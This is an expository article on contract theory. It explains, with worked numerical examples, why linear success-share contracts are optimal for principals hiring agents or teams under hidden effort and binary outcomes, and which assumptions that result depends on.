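# Linear contracts when only success or failure is observed

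## What problem does a contract solve when effort is hidden?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can pay another to do something when their interests differ. Its basic case has a *principal*, who owns a project and collects the reward if it succeeds, and an *agent*, who decides whether to work on it. By custom the principal is "she" and the agent "he". Work makes success more likely, but he bears the effort and she gets the reward. If she could watch him, she could pay him only if he worked. In the cases that interest contract theorists, she sees only how the project turned out, and because luck also affects the outcome, she cannot be sure from it whether he worked. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, or hidden action. In this theory, a *contract* is a rule, fixed in advance, for what the agent receives after each outcome the principal can observe.

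The setting is common. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) mentions an employee and his manager, a lawyer and her client, a doctor and a patient, and a chief executive and the board. He adds that "effort" need not be taken literally. In *Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan count effort as invisible if nobody can measure it precisely, if checking it would cost too much, or if no court would uphold a payment that depended on it. So an owner may know who slacked and still be unable to write a contract that bases pay on it.

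### One agent and one project

Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth 0. If the single agent idles, the project cannot succeed. If he works, it succeeds with probability 0.5, and the work costs him 0.25. (*Multi-Agent Contracts*, by Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), gives these numbers to each agent in its opening example.) Effort brings in 0.5 on average and costs 0.25, which leaves a surplus of 0.25 for the principal and agent to divide.

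A flat wage will not get the agent to work. If the principal offers him 0.3 regardless of the outcome, he ends up with 0.05 if he works and 0.3 if he idles, so he idles, and she has spent 0.3 on a project that cannot succeed. Raising the wage does not help, because it adds the same amount to both options. Nor can she promise to pay him only if he works, since she cannot tell whether he did. She can only vary the difference between what he receives after success and what he receives after failure.

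Suppose the principal promises the agent 0.6 after success and nothing after failure. If he works, he expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, less his cost of 0.25, which leaves him 0.05 ahead. If he idles, he gets nothing. He therefore works, and the principal, who keeps 0.4 half the time, expects 0.2. If she promised only 0.4, working would leave him with 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.25 = −0.05, so he would stay idle.

The two gains in the successful case, 0.05 and 0.2, add up to the surplus of 0.25. The parties' expected gains always sum to the expected reward of the agent's action minus its cost (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*). For a given action, the payments only move money between the parties. But the payments also determine which action the agent takes, so the principal's choice of contract affects both the total surplus and her share of it.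 A contract that pays the agent less can lead him to choose an action that produces no surplus, which leaves her with nothing.

### From one agent to a team

Most recent work is about a principal with several agents. Each agent i either exerts effort at a cost cᵢ or exerts none at no cost. The project still has a *binary outcome*: the principal receives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If S is the set of agents who exert effort, the *success function* f gives the probability f(S) that the project succeeds. Because success is worth 1, f(S) is also the principal's expected reward before she pays anybody, so many papers call f the reward function.

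In the one-agent case, f consists of two numbers, f(∅) = 0 and f({1}) = 0.5, where ∅ is the empty set. Two agents require four numbers, and n agents require 2ⁿ, one for each possible group of workers. An agent's *marginal contribution* to a group is the success probability when he works minus the probability when he is idle, with everyone else's behavior unchanged. For an agent i in a group S, this is f(S) − f(S∖{i}), where S∖{i} means S without i. The single agent's marginal contribution is 0.5. In a team, an agent's marginal contribution usually depends on who else is working, and this dependence causes most of the difficulty of team contracts.

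Economists usually assume that f is *monotone*, meaning that an extra worker never lowers the chance of success, and that f(∅) = 0, meaning that a project fails if nobody works on it. A monotone f allows for an agent whose effort adds nothing. Babaioff and his coauthors originally assumed instead that every agent's effort strictly improves the chance of success, and that a project has some chance of succeeding even if nobody works on it.

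Everyone in the model is also *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about the average amount they will receive, not how much it might vary. They value a sure 0.3 the same as a coin toss that pays 0.6 or nothing. This assumption is restrictive, and much of classical contract theory is about what happens without it.

The principal knows the costs and the success function, so she can work out how each agent will respond to any offer. But she observes only whether the whole project succeeds or fails, so she has to base everyone's pay on that. She can't see who worked, or whether one agent's part of the job went well while another's went badly.

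### What the principal may promise

With two outcomes, a contract sets two payments for each agent, a *success payment* tᵢ(1) and a *failure payment* tᵢ(0), and the principal can choose different payments for different agents. For example, she may promise the single agent 0.7 after success and 0.1 after failure. If he works, his expected payment is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, which leaves him 0.15 after his cost. He would get only 0.1 by idling, so he works, and the principal expects to keep 0.1.

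Neither number may be negative, so the principal can pay the agent but cannot fine him. This rule is called *limited liability*, and with risk-neutral agents it is much of what makes the problem hard. Without it, as Holmström explains, the principal could rent the project to the agent, who would pay her a fixed sum and keep whatever the project earns. In the small case she would charge him 0.25. If he works, he gains 0.75 after a success and loses 0.25 after a failure, which averages to 0.25 and exactly covers his cost of effort. Because he keeps the whole reward, he has every reason to work, and she gets the entire surplus of 0.25 without needing to know what he does.

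Limited liability forbids this, because the agent would lose money after a failure. The ban costs the principal nothing here. Paying the agent 0.5 after success also brings her 0.25, because an idle agent never succeeds and so is never paid. She would lose from the ban if the project could succeed without his effort. Limited liability also means that no separate condition is needed to make sure the agent accepts the contract, since he can idle for free and never owe money.

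A *linear contract* gives agent i a fixed share αᵢ of the principal's reward, which is 1 after success and 0 after failure. He therefore receives αᵢ if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, like a salesman on pure commission. The number αᵢ is his *success share*. An *affine contract* adds a fixed payment that he receives whatever happens. For example, the contract that pays 0.7 after success and 0.1 after failure is affine, with a fixed payment of 0.1 and a share of 0.6. People often call a salary plus commission "linear", but the distinction matters a great deal here.

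When there are only two outcomes, every contract is affine. The fixed part is the failure payment, and the share is the success payment minus the failure payment, which is negative if the contract pays more for failure. So for each agent, a general contract can differ from a linear one only in whether it pays him anything when the project fails.

### The game among the agents

Under a contract t, agent i expects to be better off by

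uᵢ(S, t) = f(S) · tᵢ(1) + (1 − f(S)) · tᵢ(0) − cᵢ

if he is one of the agents in S. If he is not, the formula is the same without the −cᵢ. The principal's expected profit is the expected reward minus everything she expects to pay:

f(S) − Σᵢ [f(S) · tᵢ(1) + (1 − f(S)) · tᵢ(0)].

Under a linear contract the failure terms are zero, so agent i's expected payoff is αᵢ f(S), minus cᵢ if he works, and the principal's is (1 − Σᵢ αᵢ) f(S).

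Notice that an agent's pay depends on the project's outcome and not on his own conduct. An idle agent with a positive share collects it whenever his colleagues succeed without him. This is the familiar temptation to free-ride, and because of it each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. A contract offered to a team therefore sets up a game among its members. The standard prediction for such a game is a *pure Nash equilibrium*, a choice of effort by each agent from which no single agent gains by deviating. ("Pure" means that nobody decides by tossing a coin.) For a linear contract, the set S is an equilibrium if two conditions hold:

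αᵢ f(S) − cᵢ ≥ αᵢ f(S∖{i}) for every agent i in S,

αᵢ f(S) ≥ αᵢ f(S ∪ {i}) − cᵢ for every agent i outside S.

The first condition requires that each working agent expect at least as much from effort, after subtracting its cost, as from not working while the others in S still work. The second requires that no idle agent be better off joining them. Under a general contract the comparison is the same, with the full expression for uᵢ on both sides. A contract that meets both conditions for S *incentivizes* S.

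With one agent, the conditions give the same result as the earlier arithmetic. The set {1} is an equilibrium when 0.5α − 0.25 ≥ 0. This holds for a share of α = 0.6 but not for α = 0.4, where the equilibrium is the empty set.

At a share of exactly 0.5, the agent is indifferent between working and not working, and the convention is to assume he does what the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues, in their introduction for computer scientists, defend this convention by arguing that a tiny change in the contract would make his preference strict. That seems reasonable for one agent, since raising the share from 0.5 to 0.51 makes him strictly prefer to work and costs the principal 0.005 on average.

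The question is harder for teams, because the same contract can have several equilibria, some with much more effort than others. The usual assumption again favours the principal, letting her pick the equilibrium she likes best, which the agents then play. Babaioff and colleagues describe her as "suggesting" an equilibrium, which no agent has a reason to leave on his own. But agents who expect one another to idle may have no reason to leave that equilibrium either, and some economists require instead that the desired efforts be the only equilibrium.

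The principal's problem is to maximize her expected profit by choosing a contract and a set S that the contract incentivizes.

### Where the model comes from

Parts of this model come from older work on a somewhat different problem. In Holmström (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*, a single agent privately chooses an action, which together with chance determines a sum of money, and the sharing rule can depend only on that sum. This is the model above with more outcomes, except that the agent dislikes risk. Holmström assumed risk aversion because, without limited liability, a risk-neutral agent would have posed no problem. Tying pay to results gives a risk-averse agent a reason to work but also exposes him to luck, for which he wants compensation, and the best contract balances these two effects. The team model has no such trade-off. Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012) note in the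 journal version of *Combinatorial agency* that limited liability is what keeps the principal in that model from doing as well as she would if she could see effort.

*An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) splits the problem into two steps. It first finds the cheapest way to get the agent to choose each action, which is a convex optimization problem, and then compares the actions. Earlier work had mostly replaced the agent's choice with a first-order condition, an approach that James Mirrlees had shown to be invalid in general. Work on teams still follows these two steps, with sets of agents in place of actions. It first finds the cheapest contract that gets every agent in a set S to work, and then chooses the best S.

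Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked why a group of workers should need a principal. If the workers always divide exactly what they produce, no sharing rule makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmström's proof, gives the intuition. When output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so everybody's pay has to fall by enough to have deterred that person. But total pay can fall only by as much as output did, which is too little to deter them all. Efficient effort can be an equilibrium under a rule that sometimes leaves money undistributed, such as one that pays each worker a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. Somebody outside the team has to keep the remainder, which is one reason for having a principal.

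Holmström was interested in efficiency, whereas Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006) studied a principal who wants to maximize her own profit. They limited the model to two actions and two outcomes so they could focus on how the agents' efforts combine. In their main examples, each agent has a subtask that is more likely to succeed if he works. The project might need every subtask to succeed, or any one of them, or a chain of them, as when a message has to cross a network whose links belong to different owners. The hard question in all of these examples is which agents to hire. In work on multi-agent contracts first presented at a conference in 2023, Dütting and colleagues dropped the subtasks and started from the success function f itself, so they could ask how the problem changes with the general shape of f. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) surveys the research that followed,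 most of which uses this version of the model.

### What "without loss of generality" claims

Nearly every paper in this line soon restricts itself to linear contracts, remarking that it does so *without loss of generality*. This means that the most the principal can earn from a linear contract equals the most she can earn from any contract with non-negative payments. The linear maximum cannot be larger, because linear contracts are among those she is free to choose. Dütting and colleagues prove that the two are equal in the team model.

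This claim means only that the principal can never raise her best profit by promising an agent something for failure. Contracts that pay for failure can still get the work done, as the one paying 0.7 for success and 0.1 for failure does. The agents also need not share the principal's indifference between the two classes of contract. The single agent would much rather have the contract that pays 0.1 for failure, which leaves him 0.15, than the plain 0.6 share, which leaves him 0.05.

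## Why is a share of success always enough?

Suppose the principal promises the single agent 0.7 after success and 0.2 after failure. As before, working costs him 0.25 and gives the project an even chance of success. If he works, his expected pay is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, which leaves him 0.2 after his cost. If he idles, the project fails and he collects 0.2. He is indifferent, so by the usual convention he works, and the principal expects to keep 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05.

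Now the principal cuts both payments by 0.2, so he gets 0.5 after success and nothing after failure. His expected pay for working falls from 0.45 to 0.25, which exactly covers his cost, and he gets nothing for idling. The two options are still equally good for him, so he still works, and the principal now expects to keep 0.25. She saves 0.2 without reducing his effort because she had been paying him that amount whether he worked or not.

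The general proof applies this subtraction to every agent on a team and adds a step for contracts that pay more after failure than after success.

### The subtraction argument

Recall that every contract on two outcomes is affine, since a line passes through any two points. Write Δᵢ = tᵢ(1) − tᵢ(0) for the share, which is the gap between agent i's two payments. If he is one of the agents in S, his expected payoff is then

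uᵢ(S, t) = tᵢ(0) + Δᵢ f(S) − cᵢ.

He receives the fixed payment tᵢ(0) either way, so it cancels when he compares working with idling. An agent in S is willing to work if

Δᵢ [f(S) − f(S∖{i})] ≥ cᵢ,

and an agent outside S is willing to stay idle if

Δᵢ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] ≤ cᵢ.

In both conditions, the left side is the amount the agent's effort adds to his expected pay, which equals the gap times his marginal contribution. Only the gap matters for his decision.

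Suppose first that no agent's gap is negative. The principal can then replace each agent's two payments with Δᵢ after success and nothing after failure, which limited liability allows. This lowers agent i's payoff by tᵢ(0) whatever the agents do and whatever the outcome. Each agent therefore ranks his actions as before, so the old and new contracts have the same equilibria. In each equilibrium, the project succeeds as often as before, and the principal saves the sum of the old failure payments whether it succeeds or fails.

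A game need not have a pure Nash equilibrium, but *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) shows that the game under any linear contract has at least one. The subtraction does not change the equilibria, so the game under the original contract must have at least one too.

If an agent's gap is negative, the subtraction would turn his success payment into a fine, which limited liability forbids. But such an agent earns more when the project fails, and as long as f is monotone, his effort can never make failure more likely. Working therefore cannot raise his expected pay and may cost him something, so he idles. For example, if the principal offers the single agent 0.1 after success and 0.3 after failure, his expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 if he works and 0.3 if he idles.

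The principal may as well offer such an agent nothing at all. He will still be content to idle, and she keeps whatever she would have paid him. His colleagues have no reason to change their behavior either, because their pay depends on what he does and not on what he earns. (There is one odd case, an agent whose effort costs nothing and adds nothing. He might "work" under a negative gap, but he is just as willing to do so for free.)

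So for any contract and any set S that it incentivizes, there is a linear contract that also incentivizes S and earns the principal at least as much. If the original contract pays for failure, the linear one nearly always earns her more. A contract that pays for failure can be optimal only if she never has to make that payment, as when she promises an agent money only for failure and the project is certain to succeed. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026), which studies an agent who decides which of his possible actions to reveal to the principal, uses this stronger result. Whatever the agent reveals, her optimal contract pays him nothing for failure.

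### The cheapest share for each agent

The subtraction settles the failure payment but leaves open how large the share should be. Proposition 2.1 of *Multi-Agent Contracts*, by Dütting and colleagues, gives the answer for any set S that the principal might want to put to work. It has two parts:

- Some contract incentivizes S if and only if S contains no agent whose effort has a positive cost and a marginal contribution of zero. Whenever some contract incentivizes S, a linear one does too.
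- The cheapest contract that incentivizes S is linear. It gives each agent in S with a positive marginal contribution the share

αᵢ = cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S∖{i})],

and gives everybody else nothing.

The proof uses the two conditions above. Once the principal has fixed S, each agent's condition involves only his own payments, so she can set each agent's pay separately.

Take an agent in S whose marginal contribution is positive. Dividing his condition by that contribution gives

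tᵢ(1) ≥ tᵢ(0) + cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S∖{i})].

If the principal raises the agent's failure payment by 0.1, she must also raise the smallest acceptable success payment by 0.1 to keep the gap between them large enough. She then pays him 0.1 more whatever happens, so it is cheapest to set the failure payment to zero. With that payment at zero, the smallest success payment that satisfies the condition is the share in the proposition.

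If an agent in S has zero marginal contribution, his condition becomes 0 ≥ cᵢ. No payment can make this true if his effort has a positive cost, and it is true without payment if his effort is free. An agent outside S stays idle if the principal offers him nothing, because his condition is then 0 ≤ cᵢ. This covers every agent and proves both parts.

Suppose two agents each have a cost of 0.06. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if only agent 1 works, 0.4 if only agent 2 works, and 0.8 if both do. When both work, agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and agent 2's is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Their shares are 0.06/0.4 = 0.15 and 0.06/0.3 = 0.2, and the principal expects to keep 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52.

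Agent 2 gets the larger share, although his work costs the same and contributes less. In their introduction for computer scientists, Dütting and colleagues explain this by free-riding. An agent who contributes little would collect nearly as much by idling while his colleagues work, so he needs a large share to make effort worthwhile.

Now suppose agent 3 can only duplicate what agent 1 does. While agent 1 is working, agent 3 adds nothing, so no contract based on the project's outcome can motivate him to make an effort. If agent 1 is idle, agent 3's work makes a difference, and the principal can motivate him. The proposition therefore rules out combinations of agents rather than individual agents. If every agent always adds something, the principal can motivate any team. She may not want to, since the shares may add up to more than 1.

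Babaioff and colleagues had already derived the same formula for the cheapest share. Effort always helps in their model, so the case of zero contribution never came up. They normalized both the principal's value for a failed project and the failure payment to zero, without arguing that the payment should be zero. Setting the value of failure to zero only fixes the point from which to measure the principal's gains, whereas setting the payment to zero changes what the agent receives and is harmless only because of the subtraction argument.

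### Agents with more than two options

So far each agent has either worked or idled, but the subtraction does not depend on this. Suppose a single agent can choose any action a from some list, where a costs him c(a) and leads to success with probability p(a). From each action he expects

t(0) + Δ p(a) − c(a).

Removing t(0) lowers all of these numbers by the same amount, so the action that was best for him before is still best.

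The argument for a negative gap also assumes that doing nothing costs the agent nothing and that no other action has a lower chance of success. An agent who earns more from failure than from success will then do nothing, or choose another costless action with the same chance of success, and the principal can again stop paying him.

In *Combinatorial Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2021) study an agent who can take any subset of n actions, which gives him 2ⁿ options, more than a million if n is 20. They assume that the cost of a set of actions is the sum of their individual costs, that an extra action never lowers the chance of success, and that the project fails if he does nothing. Doing nothing is therefore free and least productive, so a single number α is enough to describe the contract, however many actions there are.

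A share of success is also enough when the options form a continuum. In *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids*, Klimm, Lippke and Warode (2026) consider an agent who divides his effort among several activities that draw on shared resources, such as a contractor whose projects share the same working hours. Their proof uses the same subtraction, and they have formalized it in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof also covers shares above 1, since a principal who offers such a share pays out at least as much as she takes in and would do no worse by offering nothing. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) uses a variant of the argument for a principal who does not know what type of agent she faces.

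The formula for the cheapest share, however, was derived for agents with two options, and it has to change. Feldman gives an example with three actions, which add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the probability of success and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Action 1 is worth the agent's while once 0.3α reaches 0.1, which happens at α = 1/3. Action 2 becomes worthwhile at α = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and action 3 at α = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As his share rises, he therefore behaves as follows:

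| Agent's share | What he does | Probability of success | Most the principal can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| from 1/3 to below 0.5 | action 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| from 0.5 to below 0.8 | actions 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 or more | all three actions | 1 | 0.2 |

Within each row, the principal does best at the lowest share, because a higher one costs her more without changing what the agent does. Her best contract overall pays a share of 0.5. A contract that pays 0.6 after success and 0.1 after failure also pays 0.5 more for success than for failure, so the agent again chooses actions 1 and 2, but the principal keeps only 0.15 on average.

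The lowest share in each row is the extra cost of moving up from the row above, divided by the extra probability of success. For actions 1 and 2 together, this is (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.5. With a single agent who has two options, the only row above is idleness, so the ratio is his cost divided by his marginal contribution.

The principal loses the freedom to choose any combination of actions, because the agent's share applies to all three. She cannot get this agent to carry out action 3 alone, since a share large enough for action 3 is more than enough for the other two. If a separate agent performed each action, she could give the third a share of 0.8 and the others nothing.

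*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* combines both difficulties by studying teams whose members each have several actions. The subtraction works for each agent as before, so the principal still needs only one share per agent. But Dütting and colleagues point out that the best shares no longer have a simple formula, because a share can now be too high as well as too low.

One agent in the example has a cheap action that costs 0.1 and an expensive one that costs 0.24. If his colleague is idle, the project succeeds with probability 7/16 under the cheap action, 3/4 under the expensive one, and 7/8 under both. He takes only the cheap action if his share is between about 0.23 and 0.45. Above 0.45 he switches to the expensive one alone, and from 0.8 he takes both. Finding the range of shares that leads to a particular choice can require comparing that choice with exponentially many others.

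### Is the result almost a tautology?

A skeptic could object that this proves very little, because once the failure payment is zero, the contract only pays for success, and any such payment is some share of the reward. For a job worth 1, a bonus of 0.5 for finishing is the same contract as a 50% commission.

The literature also treats the result as routine. *Combinatorial Contracts* states it without proof, as a simple observation. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2023), in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts*, call it well known. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) relies on it when setting up the model.

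Calling the contract "linear" means little when one project either succeeds or fails. People usually praise linear pay because it rises in proportion to output, with no thresholds or caps, but here there are no degrees of success to reward. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer a commission to a sales quota, since the two are the same when there is only one sale to make.

But the skeptic assumes a failure payment of zero, which is what needed proof. The definition of a contract allows base pay, and most employees receive some. In this model, a principal who offers it is giving money away. She does not need it to attract the agent, who can always accept the contract and idle without losing anything, or to protect him from bad luck, because he is risk-neutral. Base pay can become useful when these assumptions fail.

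The result also makes the principal's problem smaller. A general contract for n agents contains 2n payments, and a linear one contains n shares. When each agent has only two options, the principal only has to choose a set S of agents, and Proposition 2.1 then determines the shares. With a single agent who has many actions, she needs to find only one number between 0 and 1. But Klimm and colleagues prove that finding the best share is NP-hard when the agent's costs are quadratic, even though it is easy to compute how he will respond to any given share.

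The word "linear" adds information only when the principal's reward can take more than two values. If she gives an agent a fixed share of the reward, an action matters to them only through its cost and the average reward it produces. Nothing would change for either of them if each action instead led to either a fixed prize or nothing, with the same average. So, as Ezra and colleagues note, finding the best contract for a project that succeeds or fails is equivalent to finding the best linear contract for one with more outcomes.

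With more than two outcomes, though, the best linear contract is not always the best contract overall. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the reward is 0, 1 or 7. The optimal contract pays 3 for a reward of 7 and nothing for a reward of 1. A linear contract can't do this because it must pay seven times as much for a reward of 7 as for a reward of 1.

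## Which assumptions does the result need?

The standard model assumes that payments to agents are never negative, a failed project is worth nothing, extra effort never lowers the chance of success, and agents are risk-neutral and have no better outside option. Dropping these assumptions one at a time shows which ones are needed for a linear contract to earn the principal as much as any other contract.

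The model also assumes that the project fails if nobody works on it, but the result does not need this, because the subtraction argument works whatever the project's chance of success is without the agent.

### Fines, and selling the project to the agent

Suppose a project with one agent succeeds with probability 0.2 if he idles and 0.6 if he works, and working costs him 0.2. His marginal contribution is 0.4, so the smallest share that gets him to work is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The principal then expects to keep half of 0.6, which is 0.3. If she paid him nothing and let him idle, she would expect only 0.2.

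Without limited liability, the principal can fine the agent. She can offer him 0.4 after success and take 0.1 from him after failure. If he works, he expects 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2, which exactly covers his cost. If he idles, he expects 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. Both choices leave him with zero, so he is willing to work, and the principal expects to keep 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is the whole surplus.

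The contract with the fine is the 50% share with 0.1 taken off both payments. So the subtraction argument still works without limited liability, but the principal no longer has to stop when the failure payment reaches zero. She can keep subtracting until the agent would rather reject the contract. If he has only 0.05 to lose, she can subtract only 0.05, which leaves her with 0.35.

She could also sell him the project, much as Holmström's principal rents it out. At a price of 0.4, he would gain 0.6 after success and lose 0.4 after failure. If he works, this averages to 0.2, which again just covers his cost. Her profit is the same as with the small fine, but he has four times as much to lose. But an owner who keeps the whole reward will choose whichever action creates the most surplus, whereas a fine of 0.1 suits one particular cost and one pair of probabilities. Lecture notes from the University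 of Helsinki (2005) also find, in another two-outcome case, that the optimal contract for a risk-neutral agent amounts to selling him the project.

The usual objection to selling, which also appears in lecture slides from Columbia University, is that the agent may have to bear very bad outcomes. Dütting and colleagues, in their introduction for computer scientists, defend limited liability because it rules out "trivial but unrealistic solutions". Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, argue that almost everyone who signs a contract has limited liability in practice. Minimum-wage laws impose it on employers, and an entrepreneur's equity cannot be worth less than zero. These are good reasons to study the model with limited liability, but the result then gives no support to linear contracts where agents can afford to put down a deposit.

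In a team, the ban on fines usually lowers the principal's profit even if the project fails when nobody works, because an idle agent may still benefit from his colleagues' work. The two agents whose efforts cost 0.06 each and who receive shares of 0.15 and 0.2 succeed together with probability 0.8, so their expected gains after costs are 0.06 and 0.1. If the principal could subtract those amounts from their payments, her profit would rise from 0.52 to 0.68.

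How much a ban on fines costs also depends on what else the principal may not do. Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues (2026), in *Anonymous Contracts*, study a principal who sees whether each agent has succeeded at his own task, where an idle agent never succeeds. If she can set a different payment for each agent, she gets the whole surplus without fining anybody. If she has to pay all successful agents the same amount, limited liability can cost her most of the surplus. With fines she can get all of it back, provided that no two agents have the same chance of success. (The common payment may depend on how many of them succeed, which is what makes this possible.)

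### A failed project that is still worth something

Suppose the principal's reward is 1 if the project succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. The agent can raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.5 at a cost of 0.1. The principal's average reward is 0.75 if the agent works and 0.5 if he idles.

A linear contract gives the agent a share α of the whole reward, so he expects to collect 0.5α even if he does nothing. He works if 0.75α − 0.1 ≥ 0.5α, which requires a share of at least 0.4. At that share the principal expects to keep 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 she would expect if she paid him nothing, so he does not work under the best linear contract.

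A bonus of 0.2 for success, with nothing for failure, also gets him to work, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 covers his cost. It leaves the principal with 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. The bonus is 40% of the 0.5 difference between success and failure, the same percentage as in the linear contract. She saves money because she no longer gives him 40% of the 0.5 she would receive anyway. A firm faces the same choice when it pays a salesman commission in a territory where customers would place many of their orders without him.

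A linear contract can lose to the bonus contract here because the subtraction argument against fixed payments does not cover negative ones. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) states the condition: an affine contract never earns the principal more than the linear contract with the same share, as long as its fixed part and its share are both non-negative. Written as a function of the reward, the bonus contract pays 40% of the reward, minus 0.2, so its fixed part is negative even though neither payment is.

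The principal should still pay nothing for failure. Gottlieb and Moreira prove this for any two values of output, even when the principal does not know what kind of agent she is dealing with. The best contract pays only a bonus for the higher output, and the bonus is smaller than the difference between the two outputs. Setting the value of failure to zero, as most papers do, is therefore harmless if the agent's share is a share of the improvement. If it is a share of everything the principal receives, the claim is false in this example.

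The difference is sharper when failure causes a loss. If the principal loses 0.5 when the project fails, an agent who receives a share of her reward would have to bear part of that loss. Limited liability forbids this, so it rules out every linear contract with a positive share, but she can still offer him a bonus for success.

### Actions that no share can induce

The assumption that effort never lowers the chance of success matters only for contracts that pay more after failure than after success. Suppose a single agent can take a free action that succeeds with probability 0.5 or one that costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.2. No linear contract will get him to take the costly action, because with a share α he expects 0.5α from the free action and only 0.2α − 0.1 from the costly one.

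A payment of 1/3 for failure and nothing for success will get the agent to take the costly action. He then expects 0.8/3 − 0.1 = 1/6 from the costly action and 0.5/3 = 1/6 from the free one, so he is willing to take whichever one the principal prefers. But she has no reason to want the costly action, because she would expect a reward of 0.2 and a payment of about 0.27, losing about 0.07 on average. If she offers him nothing, she expects 0.5.

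In this example with a single agent, some linear contract earns the principal the highest possible profit, but linear contracts cannot induce every action that other contracts can. Proposition 2.1 shows that, for teams whose members have two options each and whose success function is monotone, some linear contract earns the highest possible profit and linear contracts can induce every action that any contract can.

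The claim about profit holds for any single agent who has a free action, however badly his costly actions perform. If a contract pays him more for failure than for success, he will take a costly action only if it makes failure more likely, so whatever he chooses succeeds no more often than the free action. The principal would do at least as well by paying him nothing and letting him take the free action. Dütting and colleagues likewise state in their introduction for computer scientists that the optimal contract for one agent is linear when there are two outcomes. Their basic model does not require costlier actions to succeed more often.

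Dütting and colleagues give a test, due to Hermalin and Katz, for which actions contracts in general can induce, separate from the test for linear contracts. Some contract induces an action unless a random mixture of the agent's other actions would produce the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. The action that costs 0.1 passes, because the only alternative has a different chance of success.

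Under a linear contract, the agent's expected payoff from each action is a straight line in his share α, which ranges from 0 to 1. A linear contract can induce an action only if the action's line is the highest, or tied for highest, at some share. For example, no linear contract can induce an action with payoff 0.2α − 0.1 when another action pays 0.5α, because the first line is lower at every share.

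Some actions fail both tests. In Feldman's example of an agent with three actions, no contract, linear or otherwise, can get him to take action 3 by itself, because actions 1 and 2 together have the same chance of success and cost half as much.

### When one agent's action weakens another's incentive

In a team, an action that does no good in itself may still be worth inducing, because it can change what somebody else does. Suppose agent 1 looks after a fallback plan, which gives the project an even chance even if agent 2 does nothing. He can keep the fallback for free or dismantle it at a cost of 0.001. Agent 2 can idle for free or work at a cost of 0.3. The project's chances of success are as follows:

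| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 keeps the fallback | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 dismantles it | 0.9 | 0 |

If dismantling counts as agent 1's effort, the success function is not monotone, since this effort always lowers the chance of success.

Under a linear contract, agent 1 will never dismantle the fallback, because doing so costs him money and makes success less likely. With the fallback in place, agent 2's work adds only 0.41 to the chance of success. To work, he needs a share of at least 0.3/0.41, or about 0.73, which would leave the principal with at most 0.24. The most she can earn from any linear contract is 0.5, which she gets by offering both agents nothing and relying on the fallback.

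Now suppose she promises 0.1 to agent 1 if the project fails and one third to agent 2 if it succeeds. With the fallback gone, agent 2's work adds 0.9 to the chance of success and so raises his expected pay by 0.9/3 = 0.3, which covers his cost. Agent 1 expects 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.009 if he dismantles the fallback and 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 if he keeps it. Both are willing to do as she wants, and she expects to keep 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.59.

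Her advantage does not depend on the agents being indifferent. If she raises the two payments to 0.11 and 0.34, each agent strictly prefers what she wants him to do, and she still keeps 0.583.

In the monotone case, the principal could stop paying an agent who earns more from failure. If she stops paying agent 1 here, he keeps the fallback. A third of the reward is then no longer enough to make agent 2 work, because his effort would bring him an extra 0.41/3, or about 0.14, at a cost of 0.3. The principal is left with two thirds of 0.5.

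Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2009), in *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, found a related effect in a model where effort always helps. The principal can earn more by removing an agent from the project than by letting him idle. In their example, two agents have a subtask each, and the project succeeds if either subtask does. A subtask succeeds with probability 0.8 if its agent works, at a cost of 1 to him, and 0.2 if he idles. When success is worth 4 to the principal, she wants only one agent to work. She keeps 1.61 on average if the other idles on the project, but about 1.87 if she removes him.

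The idle agent costs the principal nothing directly, and he raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.84. But he also reduces how much the working agent's effort adds to that chance, from 0.6 to 0.48. The principal must therefore raise the payment for success from 1.67 to 2.08 to get the working agent to make the effort, and this costs her more than she gains from the extra chance of success.

The same effect can influence how a firm organizes its work. Babaioff and colleagues consider a product with two parts and two workers for each part. The firm can combine any good first part with any good second part, or it can divide the workers into two fixed pairs, so that one pair must get both parts right. Fixed pairs waste some good parts, but in one numerical case they earn the principal 75.6, against about 74 for the flexible arrangement, because the workers have less chance to free-ride.

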